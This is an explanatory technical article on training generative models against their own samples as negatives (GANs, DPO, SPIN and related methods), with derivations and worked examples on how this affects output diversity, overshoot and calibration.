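# Treating a model's own outputs as negatives: effects on diversity and calibration

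## What does it mean to treat a model's own outputs as negatives?

A generative model is a computer program that produces new texts or images after training on existing ones. In one family of methods for improving such models, developers assemble a reference set of texts or images that they label as good, and draw fresh samples from the model they are training. They label every sample as worse without looking at it, and train the model to tell the two groups apart. The samples are called self-generated negatives. The approach has been used in image generation since 2014 and later spread to simulated control tasks and language models.

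Researchers disagree about how treating a model's own outputs as negatives affects the range of what it produces. Good samples get the same label as bad ones, so the training might suppress valid ways of writing or drawing. It might also widen the range by reducing habits that appear too often.

### Distributions, likelihood and discriminators

Given a prompt $x$, a language model defines a probability distribution over answers. It assigns a probability $p_\theta(y|x)$ to every possible answer $y$, where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters (its adjustable numbers). The model builds an answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and the probability of the whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Sampling means drawing an answer at random according to these probabilities, so one prompt can produce many answers, some likely and some rare. An image generator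 also defines a probability distribution, but with some designs we can only draw samples and cannot compute the probability of a given image.

The ordinary way to fit a model to a reference set is maximum likelihood, which practitioners call supervised fine-tuning when they apply it to a language model that already works. They adjust $\theta$ to make the reference answers more probable, by minimising

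$$L(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log p_\theta(y|x)\big],$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over prompts and answers in the reference set. The loss is lowest when the model's distribution equals the distribution behind the reference set. No term in it involves the model's own samples.

The model's own samples serve as negatives in training a discriminator, a classifier that takes one text or image and estimates the probability that it came from the reference set rather than from the model. *Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014) trained such a classifier alongside a generator. The *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017), a long introduction to these networks, explains that the labels depend only on source, with every example from the data labelled 1 and every example from the generator labelled 0. From these labels, a well-trained discriminator recovers the density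 ratio, which is how likely a sample is under the reference distribution divided by how likely it is under the model. A ratio of 3 means that the reference distribution produces the sample three times as often as the model does.

### The DPO loss

Work on language models often does without a separate discriminator and trains on pairs of answers. The standard tool is direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback. Each training example holds a prompt, a chosen answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$. The loss is

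$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{p_\theta(y_w|x)}{p_0(y_w|x)} - \beta \log \frac{p_\theta(y_l|x)}{p_0(y_l|x)}\right)\right].$$

Here $p_0$ is a frozen model, usually a copy of the model from before this training. The DPO literature calls it the reference model, but the name is unrelated to the reference set. The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the loss ties the trained model to the frozen one. An answer's implicit reward is $\beta \log (p_\theta / p_0)$, which is positive if training has made the answer more probable and negative if training has made it less probable.

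At the start the two models are identical, so both implicit rewards are zero and the loss is $\log 2$, about 0.69. Suppose that $\beta$ is 0.1 and that training doubles the probability of the chosen answer and halves that of the rejected one. The loss falls to about 0.63. It would fall to the same value if the chosen answer's probability halved and the rejected answer's dropped to an eighth of its initial value, because the loss depends only on the gap between the two rewards. DPO can therefore reduce its loss while the chosen answer becomes less likely, an outcome known as likelihood displacement.

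Each gradient step raises the log-probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one. These changes are weighted more heavily for pairs that the implicit reward ranks incorrectly. Rafailov and colleagues found that a naive version without this weighting can cause a language model to degenerate.

### The training loop

In self-play fine-tuning, a language model learns over repeated rounds to prefer reference answers to answers generated by its previous version. *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2024) introduced the original method, SPIN.

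1. Take the prompts of the reference set and let the current model answer each of them.
2. Pair each of these answers with the reference answer to the same prompt. Mark the reference answer as chosen and the model's answer as rejected.
3. Freeze the current model and train a copy of it to widen the gap between the two, with a loss of the same form as DPO's.
4. Put the trained copy in the place of the old model and begin again.

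Chen and colleagues started with a seven-billion-parameter chat model that had already undergone supervised fine-tuning on these dialogues. They drew 50,000 prompts, and from the second round on they combined the newest samples with those from the previous round, for a total of 100,000. In one of their examples, the labels worked as intended. The prompt asks how commuters in Southampton mostly travel. The reference answer includes a disclaimer about lacking current data and names buses as historically the most popular choice. The model's answer gives exact percentages for cars, public transport, bicycles and walking, which it had probably made up. After one round, the model described the city's transport without the figures.

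That answer was rejected because the model wrote it, not because of its figures, so a careful, accurate answer would have been rejected too. *Triplets Better Than Pairs* (2026), a later variant of the method, considers the limiting case in which the model's answer matches the reference answer word for word. The two terms in the loss then cancel, and the pair has no effect. If the model's answer is equally good but worded differently, the terms don't cancel, and the answer is a false negative, meaning a good output labeled negative because of its source.

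Chen and colleagues describe their reference set as human data, but the dialogues came from a corpus generated with OpenAI's models. "Better" in this experiment therefore meant "written by a different model", and the reference set was missing any ways of writing that the other model lacked.

### Three practices that are easy to confuse

Blanket negative labels are used in four main settings. In generative adversarial networks (GANs), which Goodfellow and colleagues designed, a generator learns to produce images that a discriminator classifies as real. In adversarial imitation, which Ho and Ermon (2016) introduced, a learner is rewarded for behaviour that a discriminator cannot distinguish from an expert's. In self-play fine-tuning, the language model itself acts as the discriminator through its implicit reward. *Direct Discriminative Optimization* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applies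 the same idea to fine-tuning finished image generators, using the ratio between the trained and the frozen model's probabilities as the discriminator.

In a different practice, a judge or a checker decides which of the model's outputs are bad. In the usual DPO recipe, the model writes two answers to each prompt and a person picks the better one. The model wrote both answers, so the label doesn't depend on authorship. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards replaces the person with an automatic test, such as whether a program passes its unit tests. Diversity can still collapse, which *Right in the Right Way* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2026) counts among the well-documented failures of training on such tests. The paper's own method combines the two practices. A checker first throws out the wrong answers, and a discriminator then learns to separate the correct ones from human work,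 so even a correct answer is labeled negative.

The third practice uses the model's outputs as *good* examples. "Model collapse" refers to this setting, though readers often apply the term more widely. In *Large Language Models Suffer From Their Own Output*, Briesch, Sobania and Rothlauf (2023) trained a small language model on 10,000 logical expressions, sampled 10,000 new ones from it, trained a fresh model on those, and continued for 50 generations. When each generation learned only from the last one's output, every sampled expression was correct by the sixth generation, but by the thirty-ninth the samples had no variety left. Measuring only quality would have missed this loss. The result is poor evidence against self-generated negatives, because the training pushed towards the model's samples rather than away from them.

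In *Neon*, Alemohammad, Wang and Baraniuk (2025) briefly fine-tune an image generator on its own pictures, which makes it worse. They then return to the original parameters and move them in the opposite direction. The resulting model beats the original, and they report that it shifts probability towards kinds of image that the original under-represented. Their proof requires the sampling procedure to favour outputs that are already likely, as common settings do. For a strong model whose sampler favours rare outputs, the same theory predicts that the reversed step makes the model worse.

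### Diversity and calibration

"Diversity" covers at least three things. Diversity within one output is the variety inside a single text or picture, such as the range of words in one story. Diversity across samples for one prompt is how much the results differ when a user repeats a request. Diversity across models is how much the answers of separately built systems differ. One kind can be high while another is low. For example, a model may write stories with a rich vocabulary but give them all the same plot, and ten models may each give varied answers that cover the same range.

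Most of the dispute concerns variety across samples. Briesch and colleagues measured it as the number of token edits needed to turn one sampled expression into another, divided by the length of the longer one and averaged over all pairs. A value near zero means the samples are almost copies. A fall in such a measure is a form of homogenization, a narrowing of the range of outputs within one model or across many. The extreme form is mode collapse, in which a model loses whole kinds of output that its training data contain. Minority styles, which are valid ways of writing or depicting that are rare in the reference set or in the model's output, would presumably disappear first. An average over all pairs may barely change when they do.

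Calibration is agreement between a model's probabilities and real frequencies. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) distinguish four kinds in *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization*, two of which matter here. Calibration to correctness means that about 80 percent of the answers a model gives with 80 percent confidence are right. A model that confidently counts two Rs in "strawberry" is poorly calibrated in this sense. Calibration to a reference distribution means that each kind of output appears as often as it should. Asked for a random number from 1 to 10, a model should pick each number a tenth of the time, but Hu and colleagues report that GPT-4o may pick 7 in more than 60 percent of cases. Any single 7 is a valid answer, so the fault shows only across many samples, as a loss of both diversity and calibration.

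### Forward and reverse KL

To say how far a model is from its reference distribution, researchers mostly use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It has two directions. Write $p$ for the reference distribution and $q$ for the model:

$$\text{forward: } \sum_y p(y)\log\frac{p(y)}{q(y)} \qquad \text{reverse: } \sum_y q(y)\log\frac{q(y)}{p(y)}$$

Forward KL penalizes a model for missing what the data contain, while reverse KL penalizes it for producing what the data lack. Suppose 90 percent of the letters in a reference set are formal and 10 percent are casual. A model that writes only formal letters has an infinite forward KL, because it gives casual letters zero probability, but its reverse KL is only 0.11. A second model produces gibberish a fifth of the time and otherwise keeps the nine-to-one mix. Its forward KL is only 0.22, but its reverse KL is infinite because the reference set contains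 no gibberish.

Maximum likelihood minimises forward KL. Zheng and colleagues argue that this makes a model too small to fit the data exactly spread its probability too widely in order to cover everything, which produces blurry images. They use self-generated negatives partly to exploit reverse KL. With limited capacity, reverse KL can lead a model to drop the casual letters. But the *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* notes that reverse KL favours as many modes of the data as the model can represent, whereas GANs often settle on fewer, even when trained to minimise forward KL. It concludes that mode collapse in GANs comes from a defect in the training procedure rather than the choice of divergence.

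### The dispute

*On Positive-Unlabeled Classification in GAN* (Guo, Xu and colleagues, 2020) gives a reason to expect harm from treating a model's outputs as negatives. A standard GAN labels generated images as negative throughout training, even though they improve and may at times look more realistic than the real ones. The paper proposes treating them as unlabeled instead, a mixture of good and bad, as in positive-unlabeled learning. On this view, labeling every output negative penalizes the good ones, and the share of negatives that are mislabeled grows as the model improves. A model trained this way would move away from valid outputs that are missing from the reference set and toward those it contains.

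Damani and colleagues expect this training to make a model's output more varied. A discriminator can exploit any feature that occurs "suspiciously often" in the output, so the training penalises the tics and templates that make it monotonous. If 200 of 1,000 reference stories end in a twist and 600 of 1,000 stories from the model do, twist endings get 200 positive labels and 600 negative ones, and training makes them less common. If 300 of the reference stories use a first-person narrator and only 100 of the model's do, training makes that style more common. The model's output becomes more varied even though many good stories are labelled negative.

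The same arithmetic shows where the hopeful view can fail. Suppose 20 of the model's stories are in dialect and none of the reference stories are. Dialect then gets 20 negative labels and no positive ones, however well the model writes it. Even for styles that the reference set contains, the counts predict the effect of training only if positive and negative labels cancel inside a neural network. They may not, because training against one answer also changes the probabilities of others.

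## What distribution does the objective aim at?

The objective's ideal solution is the distribution the model would reach if positive and negative labels cancelled exactly, the model could represent any distribution, and training continued until the loss reached its minimum. For the simplest version of the method, this is the reference distribution, with every style in its proper proportion. Developers mostly use other versions, whose ideal solution overshoots the reference distribution as the model moves away from its starting point.

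### The optimal discriminator

Write $p_{\text{data}}(y)$ for the probability of an output $y$ under the reference distribution and $p_t(y)$ for its probability under the model at the start of round $t$. A discriminator $D$ receives equal numbers of samples from both and estimates the probability $D(y)$ that $y$ came from the reference set. Its loss is $-\log D(y)$ on a reference sample and $-\log(1-D(y))$ on a model sample, so each possible output contributes

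$$-p_{\text{data}}(y)\log D(y) - p_t(y)\log(1-D(y)).$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives the optimal discriminator:

$$D^*(y)=\frac{p_{\text{data}}(y)}{p_{\text{data}}(y)+p_t(y)}=\sigma\left(\log\frac{p_{\text{data}}(y)}{p_t(y)}\right).$$

The optimal discriminator gives a score of 2/3 to an output that is twice as common in the reference distribution as in the model, and 1/2 to one that is equally common in both, whatever its quality. Every model sample carries a negative label, but the discriminator gives a score of zero only to outputs that the reference distribution never produces.

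In a GAN, a separate generator trains against this discriminator. If the discriminator is always optimal, the generator minimises the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which averages the KL divergences from the two distributions to their midpoint and is zero only when they match. Goodfellow (2014), in *On distinguishability criteria for estimating generative models*, showed that to reproduce maximum likelihood, the generator's reward for an output would have to be proportional to the ratio of the data density to the generator's density. In the original game the reward is only $\log(1+\text{ratio})$, so an output that the generator produces a hundred times too rarely gets a reward of 4.6 instead of 100. An output that it never produces gets no reward, because the reward comes only from generated samples. Goodfellow also pointed out that the convergence proof for GANs assumes direct optimisation over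 distributions, and that real networks might oscillate instead.

### The model as its own discriminator

Zheng and colleagues do without the separate classifier. Nobody can compute the $p_{\text{data}}$ in the formula for $D^*$, so they put the trainable model $p_\theta$ in its place and keep $p_t$ frozen:

$$D_\theta(y)=\sigma\left(\log\frac{p_\theta(y)}{p_t(y)}\right).$$

Training $D_\theta$ to separate the two groups now changes the model itself. For a model of unlimited capacity, the classifier is optimal only when $p_\theta = p_{\text{data}}$ (the paper's Theorem 3.1). In the paper's gradient formula, the push on each output is proportional to $p_{\text{data}}(y)-p_\theta(y)$ times a positive weight. The effects of the positive and negative labels cancel when the two probabilities match, so the push stops even though the frozen model's copies of that output are still labeled negative.

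Statisticians know this approach as noise-contrastive estimation, which Gutmann and Hyvärinen proposed in 2010. It fits a model to data by training it to distinguish the data from artificial noise with a known distribution. The choice of noise doesn't change the ideal solution, provided the noise covers everything in the data, but it does change how much the model learns from each sample. Goodfellow notes that models trained against very simple noise often fit badly, because such noise is easy to distinguish from data. Self-generated negatives are much harder to distinguish from data, but they may still not be the most efficient choice. *The Optimal Noise in Noise-Contrastive Learning Is Not What You Think* (2022) shows that the best noise generally differs from the data distribution, and that the best split between data and noise is generally not equal. However, *Optimizing the Noise in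 Self-Supervised Learning* (2023) concludes that noise close to the data is probably optimal, or nearly so, in practice.

*SPACE* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applies noise-contrastive estimation to self-play fine-tuning. It proves that the loss is lowest at the reference distribution and that a model already there stays there. The loss corrects for the ratio of negatives to reference answers, so developers can generate several negatives per answer without changing where the loss is lowest. An older method for images, reviewed in *Resisting Large Data Variations via Introspective Transformation Network* (2018), multiplies the model's probability of each image by a classifier's odds that the image is real, then rescales. One such step gives the data distribution if the classifier is perfect, and it doesn't increase forward KL as long as the classifier does better than chance.

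Goodfellow also considered an extreme case in which the negatives come from a fresh copy of the model after every training step. The negatives then contribute exactly zero on average, because a model's probabilities sum to one and so the gradient of its log-probability averages to zero over its own samples. That leaves half the maximum-likelihood gradient, so on average the procedure is supervised fine-tuning at half speed.

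The same cancellation occurs in the methods of Zheng and Chen at the first step of every round, when the trained and frozen models are still identical. On average, the negatives affect the gradient only once the two models differ. In a finite batch their contribution won't cancel exactly, and *Optimizing the Noise in Self-Supervised Learning* warns that the contrastive gradient can be noisier than the maximum-likelihood one.

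### How SPIN overshoots

Chen and colleagues assume that some setting of the parameters reproduces the reference distribution exactly. Under that assumption, they prove in Theorem 5.2 that a model that already matches the reference distribution can't lower its loss by changing. If the model doesn't match, it can lower its loss for some value of $\lambda$, their symbol for the $\beta$ of the DPO loss.

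SPIN's ideal loss has its minimum at the reference distribution, although Wang and colleagues object that the loss becomes constant near the target, making every parameter setting equally good. Their argument assumes that the two answers being compared match word for word, but answers drawn from the same distribution usually differ. When they do, any change that favours some answers over others raises the average loss above its starting value of $\log 2$, because the logistic loss is convex. The minimum is shallow when $\lambda$ is small, however, and chance differences between two finite sets of answers could easily outweigh it.

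The same reference set of letters, 90 percent formal and 10 percent casual, can show what the loss does away from the target. Suppose the model writes 12 percent casual letters and otherwise matches the reference distribution. Of 1,000 SPIN pairs, about 108 have a formal reference letter and a casual model letter, and 88 have the reverse. In the other 804, both letters have the same style, so those pairs don't affect the balance between styles. Given a mixed pair, the best possible classifier would assign a probability of 108/196, or 55 percent, to the formal letter being the reference.

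SPIN's implicit classifier computes this probability as $\sigma(\lambda u)$, where $u$ is the amount by which training has raised the log-odds of a formal letter over a casual one. A probability of 55 percent requires $\lambda u = 0.205$. If $\lambda$ is 1, then $u$ is 0.205, which lowers the casual share from 12 percent to exactly 10 percent. If $\lambda$ is 0.1, then $u$ must be ten times as large, and the casual share falls to 1.7 percent.

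Theorem 5.4 of Chen and colleagues gives the general rule. When training reaches the global minimum, and the model can represent the result, the next model is

$$p_{t+1}(y)\;\propto\;p_t(y)\left(\frac{p_{\text{data}}(y)}{p_t(y)}\right)^{1/\lambda},$$

where the sign $\propto$ means that the right-hand side still has to be rescaled to sum to one. The exponent $1/\lambda$ decides how far the model goes.

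| Casual share at the start | $\lambda=5$ (exponent 0.2) | $\lambda=1$ (exponent 1) | $\lambda=0.5$ (exponent 2) | $\lambda=0.1$ (exponent 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 11.6% | 10% | 8.3% | 1.7% |
| 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 8% | 8.4% | 10% | 12.4% | 50% |

The ideal solution overshoots the right share in both directions. A model that writes slightly too many casual letters almost stops writing them, and one that writes slightly too few ends up writing them half the time. The solution therefore does not inherently favor the majority style. A model that starts at the right share stays there whatever the exponent.

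Depending on the starting point, the overshoot can still look like a preference for the majority. If the model began with equal numbers of formal and casual letters, an exponent of 10 would cut the casual share to less than one in a billion. The objective can also reduce variety without a majority bias. If one answer has twice the density ratio of another, an exponent of 10 multiplies the first answer's probability relative to the second by 1,024. Among many possible answers, the ideal solution therefore concentrates on the few that the model most under-produces.

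Zheng and colleagues reach the same formula for images in their Theorem 3.3, with $\beta$ in place of $\lambda$. It can also be written as

$$p_{\text{data}}(y)\left(\frac{p_{\text{data}}(y)}{p_t(y)}\right)^{1/\beta-1},$$

which separates the target from the overshoot. With $\beta=1$ the second factor disappears. With a smaller $\beta$ it exaggerates whatever distinguishes the reference distribution from the old model. The authors compare this to guidance, a common trick in image generation that exaggerates the difference between a good model and a worse one while producing each picture.

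Their theorem is narrower than SPIN's because it holds for only one value of a second constant, $\alpha$, which sets the weight of the negatives. SPIN compares two answers at a time, so any constant added to both rewards cancels, and the probabilities can always be rescaled to sum to one. The image loss scores each sample separately, so an added constant doesn't cancel and this rescaling isn't available. For other values of $\alpha$ the ideal solution has no simple formula, though the authors expect some range of values to push it in the same direction.

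### What happens over repeated rounds

Theorem 5.4 describes one round. To follow several, measure the model's error as the difference between its log-odds of a casual letter and the reference distribution's. Taking logarithms in the formula gives

$$\text{error}_{t+1}=\left(1-\frac{1}{\lambda}\right)\text{error}_t.$$

The same holds for the log-odds between any two outputs. This follows from the theorem but doesn't appear in the SPIN paper. The error shrinks only if the multiplier lies between −1 and 1, which requires $\lambda > 1/2$. With $\lambda = 1$, one exact round reaches the target. When $\lambda$ is above 1, the model approaches the target steadily from one side. When $\lambda$ is between 1/2 and 1, it alternates between overshooting and undershooting the target, by less each round. At exactly 1/2, the casual share alternates between 12 and 8.3 percent indefinitely.

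With $\lambda=0.1$ the multiplier is −9. The casual share would fall from 12 percent to 1.7 percent after one exact round, then rise to more than 99.99 percent after a second. Chen and colleagues conclude from Theorem 5.4 that their process naturally converges to the reference distribution, but that conclusion requires the condition on $\lambda$, which they don't state. They observe that a smaller $\lambda$ makes each change larger, and they recommend raising $\lambda$ as the model gets close to the reference distribution.

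*Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proves convergence in the safe part of the range, where $\lambda$ is at least 1. Each exact round there multiplies the forward KL by at most $1-1/\lambda$. The paper also analyses a version with a linear loss and capped rewards as a game between a model and a reward function. The guarantee for this version applies to the average of the models from all the rounds, and the constant that restrains each update has to grow with the square root of the number of rounds. Developers keep the last model, not the average, and the paper lists this gap among the limitations of its analysis.

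### Why practice stops short of the ideal solution

The published settings fall mostly in the unstable range. Chen and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.1 for the first three rounds of SPIN and 5.0 for the fourth, which gives exponents of 10 and 0.2. An exact fourth round would remove a fifth of the remaining error. Zheng and colleagues typically set $\beta$ between 0.01 and 0.1, which gives exponents between 100 and 10. If the rounds in the unstable range had reached their ideal solutions, the models would have swung sharply from one style to another. Both groups instead report steady gains on their main scores, so training must have stopped well before reaching those solutions.

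Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that their modified objective gives useful gradients early on but doesn't ultimately converge to the data distribution. Each of their rounds took less than 1 percent of the original training. In their runs on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images, they measured FID after every 50,000 training images and started the next round from the best version. Chen and colleagues trained for two passes over the data in each round, with a peak learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷, later lowered to 1 × 10⁻⁷.

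If training stops early, the model may not reach the distribution that the exponent describes. In the letters example with $\lambda=0.1$, the loss falls steadily as the casual share drops from 12 percent to the reference share of 10 percent and then to 1.7 percent. A round that ends partway may finish close to the reference share, but the developer can't tell from the loss when the model is there. With $\lambda=1$, the loss would be lowest at 10 percent, so minimizing it would keep the model there. With $\lambda=0.1$, the developer has to stop the model near 10 percent by limiting the training or watching some outside measure. FID can register a shift in the mix of images, but a score on mathematics questions would hardly change with the share of casual letters.

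Zheng and colleagues chose such small values to keep the gradient from vanishing. The log-probability of an image can run into the thousands, and the function $\sigma$ is almost flat for inputs that large. For diffusion models, which generate an image by removing noise in steps, they also replace the exact log-probability with the error in predicting the noise at a randomly chosen step, so the exponent $1/\beta$ only loosely describes the target distribution for those models.

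### How the choice of divergence treats rare outputs

Later variants of SPIN differ in the divergence their loss is related to. *IRIS* (Liao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) places these divergences in the Rényi family, which has an adjustable order $a$. It proves that its own loss has its minimum at the reference distribution for every order. The order affects the path of training because it determines which samples count most. In the *IRIS* loss, a reference answer has a weight proportional to $(p_\theta/p_t)^{a-1}$.

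The comparison is between a reference answer whose probability has halved since the start of the round and one whose probability has doubled. The Jensen–Shannon figures follow from the noise-contrastive estimation loss, which has a different form.

| Divergence | Weight of the halved answer relative to the doubled one | Methods that Liao and colleagues place here |
|---|---|---|
| KL ($a$ close to 1) | equal | SPIN and its triplet variant |
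| Jensen–Shannon | 2 times | SPACE |
| Chi-squared ($a=2$) | 1/4 | the method of Li and colleagues |
| Hellinger ($a=1/2$) | 2 times | none before *IRIS* |

The Jensen–Shannon and Hellinger losses give more weight to answers that fall behind, which helps protect rare styles in the reference set. The two losses differ when an answer's probability is close to zero. *A Family of Computationally Efficient and Simple Estimators for Unnormalized Statistical Models* (2012) shows that the weights in noise-contrastive estimation always stay below one, which keeps the gradient stable. The Hellinger weight has no such limit before the rescaling. Liao and colleagues describe both large orders and the order 1/2 as favouring coverage of all the modes, but for reference answers their formula supports this only for the order 1/2. They compared fixed orders by benchmark accuracy, which doesn't settle which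 orders favour coverage.

The classification is also looser than the table suggests. As $a$ approaches 1, the part of the *IRIS* loss that involves the model's samples becomes the logarithm of the average of $p_\theta/p_t$ over those samples. That average is exactly 1 when the frozen model covers everything the trained one can produce, so this part is zero and only ordinary maximum likelihood remains. SPIN's actual loss keeps its negatives and behaves differently once the two models differ. The chi-squared row is also inexact, because Li and colleagues use a squared loss that gives the most weight to the reference answers furthest below a fixed reward, which is the opposite of the weighting in the table.

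Li and colleagues derive the best possible reward for several of these methods, and the formulas show more directly what happens to a rare style. Suppose casual letters have fallen to 1 percent of the model's output, against 10 percent in the reference distribution. Compare them with a common style that stands at 51 percent when it should be at 60, which is also nine points short. With a linear loss and a capped reward, both styles get the full reward, since only the direction of the error counts. Under the chi-squared version the reward is proportional to

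$$\frac{p_{\text{data}}-p_t}{p_{\text{data}}+p_t},$$

so the casual letters get 82 percent of the maximum and the common style gets 8 percent. SPIN's logistic loss uses the logarithm of the density ratio, which is 2.3 for the casual letters and 0.16 for the common style.

Unlike the chi-squared reward, the logarithmic reward has no cap. If casual letters fell to one in a million, their logarithmic reward would rise to 11.5, while their chi-squared reward could rise only from 82 to 100 percent of its maximum. The cap limits overshoot in each round but also slows the recovery of a style the model has almost lost.

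### The assumptions behind the theorems

All these results assume that the model can represent the ideal solution. If it can't, the choice of divergence affects which distribution the model learns as well as the path training takes to reach it. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026), a survey that treats SPIN as a form of adversarial imitation, defines a fitted distribution as mode-seeking if it covers less than the true one and mode-covering if it covers more. In a toy example from Zheng and colleagues, maximum likelihood left the model too spread out, and their method then concentrated it on the main mode.

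They credit this partly to reverse KL, but their loss doesn't behave like reverse KL when a model drops a style. Its reference term, $-\log\sigma(\beta\log(p_\theta/p_t))$, grows without limit as the probability of a reference sample approaches zero, just as in maximum likelihood. But a small $\beta$ weakens this protection against dropping styles. If a reference answer becomes a thousand times less likely, its loss rises from 0.69 to 6.9 when $\beta$ is 1, but only to 1.1 when $\beta$ is 0.1. The toy result may therefore owe more to overshoot than to reverse KL, since a model that starts too spread out will overcorrect and become too concentrated.

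The frozen model also has to cover the reference distribution. Language models formally meet this condition because they give every possible text some probability. But a style that the model has almost lost can dominate the ideal solution. If casual letters make up 0.01 percent of the model's outputs and the exponent is 10, the ideal solution would consist almost entirely of casual letters. For $\beta=1$, Zheng and colleagues bound both forward and reverse KL by the square root of the excess loss, but only if the density ratios stay within fixed limits.

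The theorems concern averages over whole distributions, but SPIN had 50,000 reference answers in its first round, and a long answer hardly ever occurs twice. Each exact reference text therefore has only a positive label and each model answer only a negative one, so the labels can cancel only if the network treats similar answers alike. A network that memorised the pairs could push the loss towards zero without learning how common different styles are. Li and colleagues recorded gradients in SPIN whose size fell from about 10,000 to about 0.0001, as one would expect if the model had learned to separate nearly all its training pairs.

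Finally, the reference set has to represent the target. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed reference distribution limits the model's performance, and Li and colleagues note that some reference answers may be no better than the model's own. Missing styles are a bigger problem for variety. The ideal solution gives no probability to a style that the reference distribution lacks, as with the stories in dialect, whatever the value of $\lambda$. Rare styles can also be missing by chance. A style that accounts for one answer in 100,000 has a 61 percent chance of not appearing in a random sample of 50,000 answers.

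## Where does the probability go when outputs are pushed down?

Because training usually ends before reaching the ideal solution, its effect on diversity depends on what each gradient step does. A step that makes one output less likely must make others more likely, since the probabilities sum to one. Which outputs gain probability depends mostly on how likely the rejected output was before the step.

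### One step on four options

At each position, a language model gives every token a score, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the scores $z_i$ into probabilities $p_i = e^{z_i}/\sum_j e^{z_j}$. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, derive how the scores change when a gradient step lowers the log-probability of token $y$. With step size $\eta$, the score of $y$ falls by $\eta(1-p_y)$ and the score of every other token $i$ rises by $\eta p_i$, so the scores of tokens that are already likely rise the most.

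The example in the table has four options with probabilities 0.60, 0.30, 0.08 and 0.02, and a step size of 1. The last column gives the entropy, a measure of spread that is zero when one option has all the probability and highest when all options are equally likely. The entropy is 0.95 before the step.

| Option pushed down | Probabilities after the step | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.44, 0.44, 0.09, 0.02 | 1.03 |
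| 0.30 | 0.81, 0.11, 0.06, 0.02 | 0.65 |
| 0.08 | 0.71, 0.26, 0.02, 0.01 | 0.73 |
| 0.02 | 0.69, 0.25, 0.05, 0.005 | 0.79 |

Pushing down the option with probability 0.02 frees only 0.015 of probability, yet the top option gains almost 0.09. The rest of that gain comes from the two middle options, which lose probability although neither was labeled negative.

The usual summary is that unlikely negatives sharpen a distribution and likely ones flatten it. In this example only the top option counts as likely, and pushing down the runner-up sharpens the distribution most of all. YSS, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Stabilizing RLVR Training through Entropy Dynamics*, give a formula for the effect of a small step. For a downward push on option $y$, the change in entropy $H$ is proportional to

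$$p_y(\log p_y + H)-\sum_j p_j^2(\log p_j + H).$$

The sum is never negative, so a push can raise entropy only if $p_y$ is greater than $e^{-H}$, which is 0.39 here.

### Why fresh samples cancel at first

Suppose the model draws the negatives itself, with these probabilities. In 60 percent of draws the negative is the top option, and that option's score falls by 0.40. In the other 40 percent the negative is another option, and the top option's score rises by 0.60. These changes average to zero, as do the changes to every other option's score. Goodfellow described this cancellation. In SPIN, it makes the first step of each round, on average, an ordinary fine-tuning step on the reference set, scaled by $\beta/2$.

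The cancellation requires negatives sampled from the model's full distribution. Developers often sample at a lower temperature, which makes likely tokens even more likely. At a temperature of 0.5, the top option would make up 79 percent of the negatives instead of 60 percent. Its score would then fall by 0.19 on average and the other three scores would rise, so the negatives would flatten the distribution from the first step. Alemohammad and colleagues rely on a similar condition in their proof that reversing a round of self-training helps.

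After a few steps, the trained model $p_\theta$ is no longer the frozen model $p_t$ that wrote the negatives. If all samples have equal weight, the negatives now change the score of option $i$ by $p_\theta(i)-p_t(i)$ on average, which is the amount its probability has changed since the round began. They raise options that have already risen and lower those that have already fallen. The reference samples contribute $p_{\text{data}}(i)-p_\theta(i)$, so the total is

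$$p_{\text{data}}(i)-p_t(i).$$

The update no longer depends on the current model, so it doesn't weaken as the model gets closer to the reference distribution. Suppose that distribution gives four options probabilities of 0.50, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05, which ordinary fine-tuning would converge to. With equally weighted negatives, the probabilities would be 0.31, 0.42, 0.23 and 0.04 after ten steps of size 1, and after a hundred steps the third option would have more than 99 percent of the probability.

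This runaway may partly explain why Rafailov and colleagues saw a model degenerate when they removed the weighting from DPO. When $\beta$ is small, that weighting takes effect late, so the ideal solution overshoots the reference distribution.

From SPIN's second round on, half of the negatives come from the previous round, so they are stale even at the start of the new round. By the same arithmetic, these negatives push the model further in the direction it moved in the last round, even where it has already gone too far.

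### The squeezing effect

When training pushes down unlikely outputs, probability concentrates on outputs that were already likely, which Ren and Sutherland call the "squeezing effect". They prove that, for a single softmax, the probability of the rejected option falls and that of the most likely remaining option rises. If one option already holds most of the probability, as is common in a trained language model, the probabilities of all the others fall.

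They then looked for the effect in language models with between 410 million and 2.8 billion parameters, and trained each on 5,000 preference pairs from Anthropic-HH or UltraFeedback, two public collections of ranked answers. During training they tracked the probabilities of the chosen and rejected answers, rephrasings of both, answers to other questions and random strings of words. Under DPO nearly all of these probabilities fell, including those of the chosen answers.

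The missing probability went to the tokens the model already favoured. Ren and Sutherland summed the log-probability of the model's top token at each position in a chosen answer. This total rose from −113 to −63 over eight passes through the data. Supervised fine-tuning had raised the log-probability of the chosen answers by less, from −130 to −90. The model's next-token distributions therefore became sharper along existing text. They link this sharpening to the repeated phrases that such models sometimes produce, but this measurement doesn't show how many different answers the model would write.

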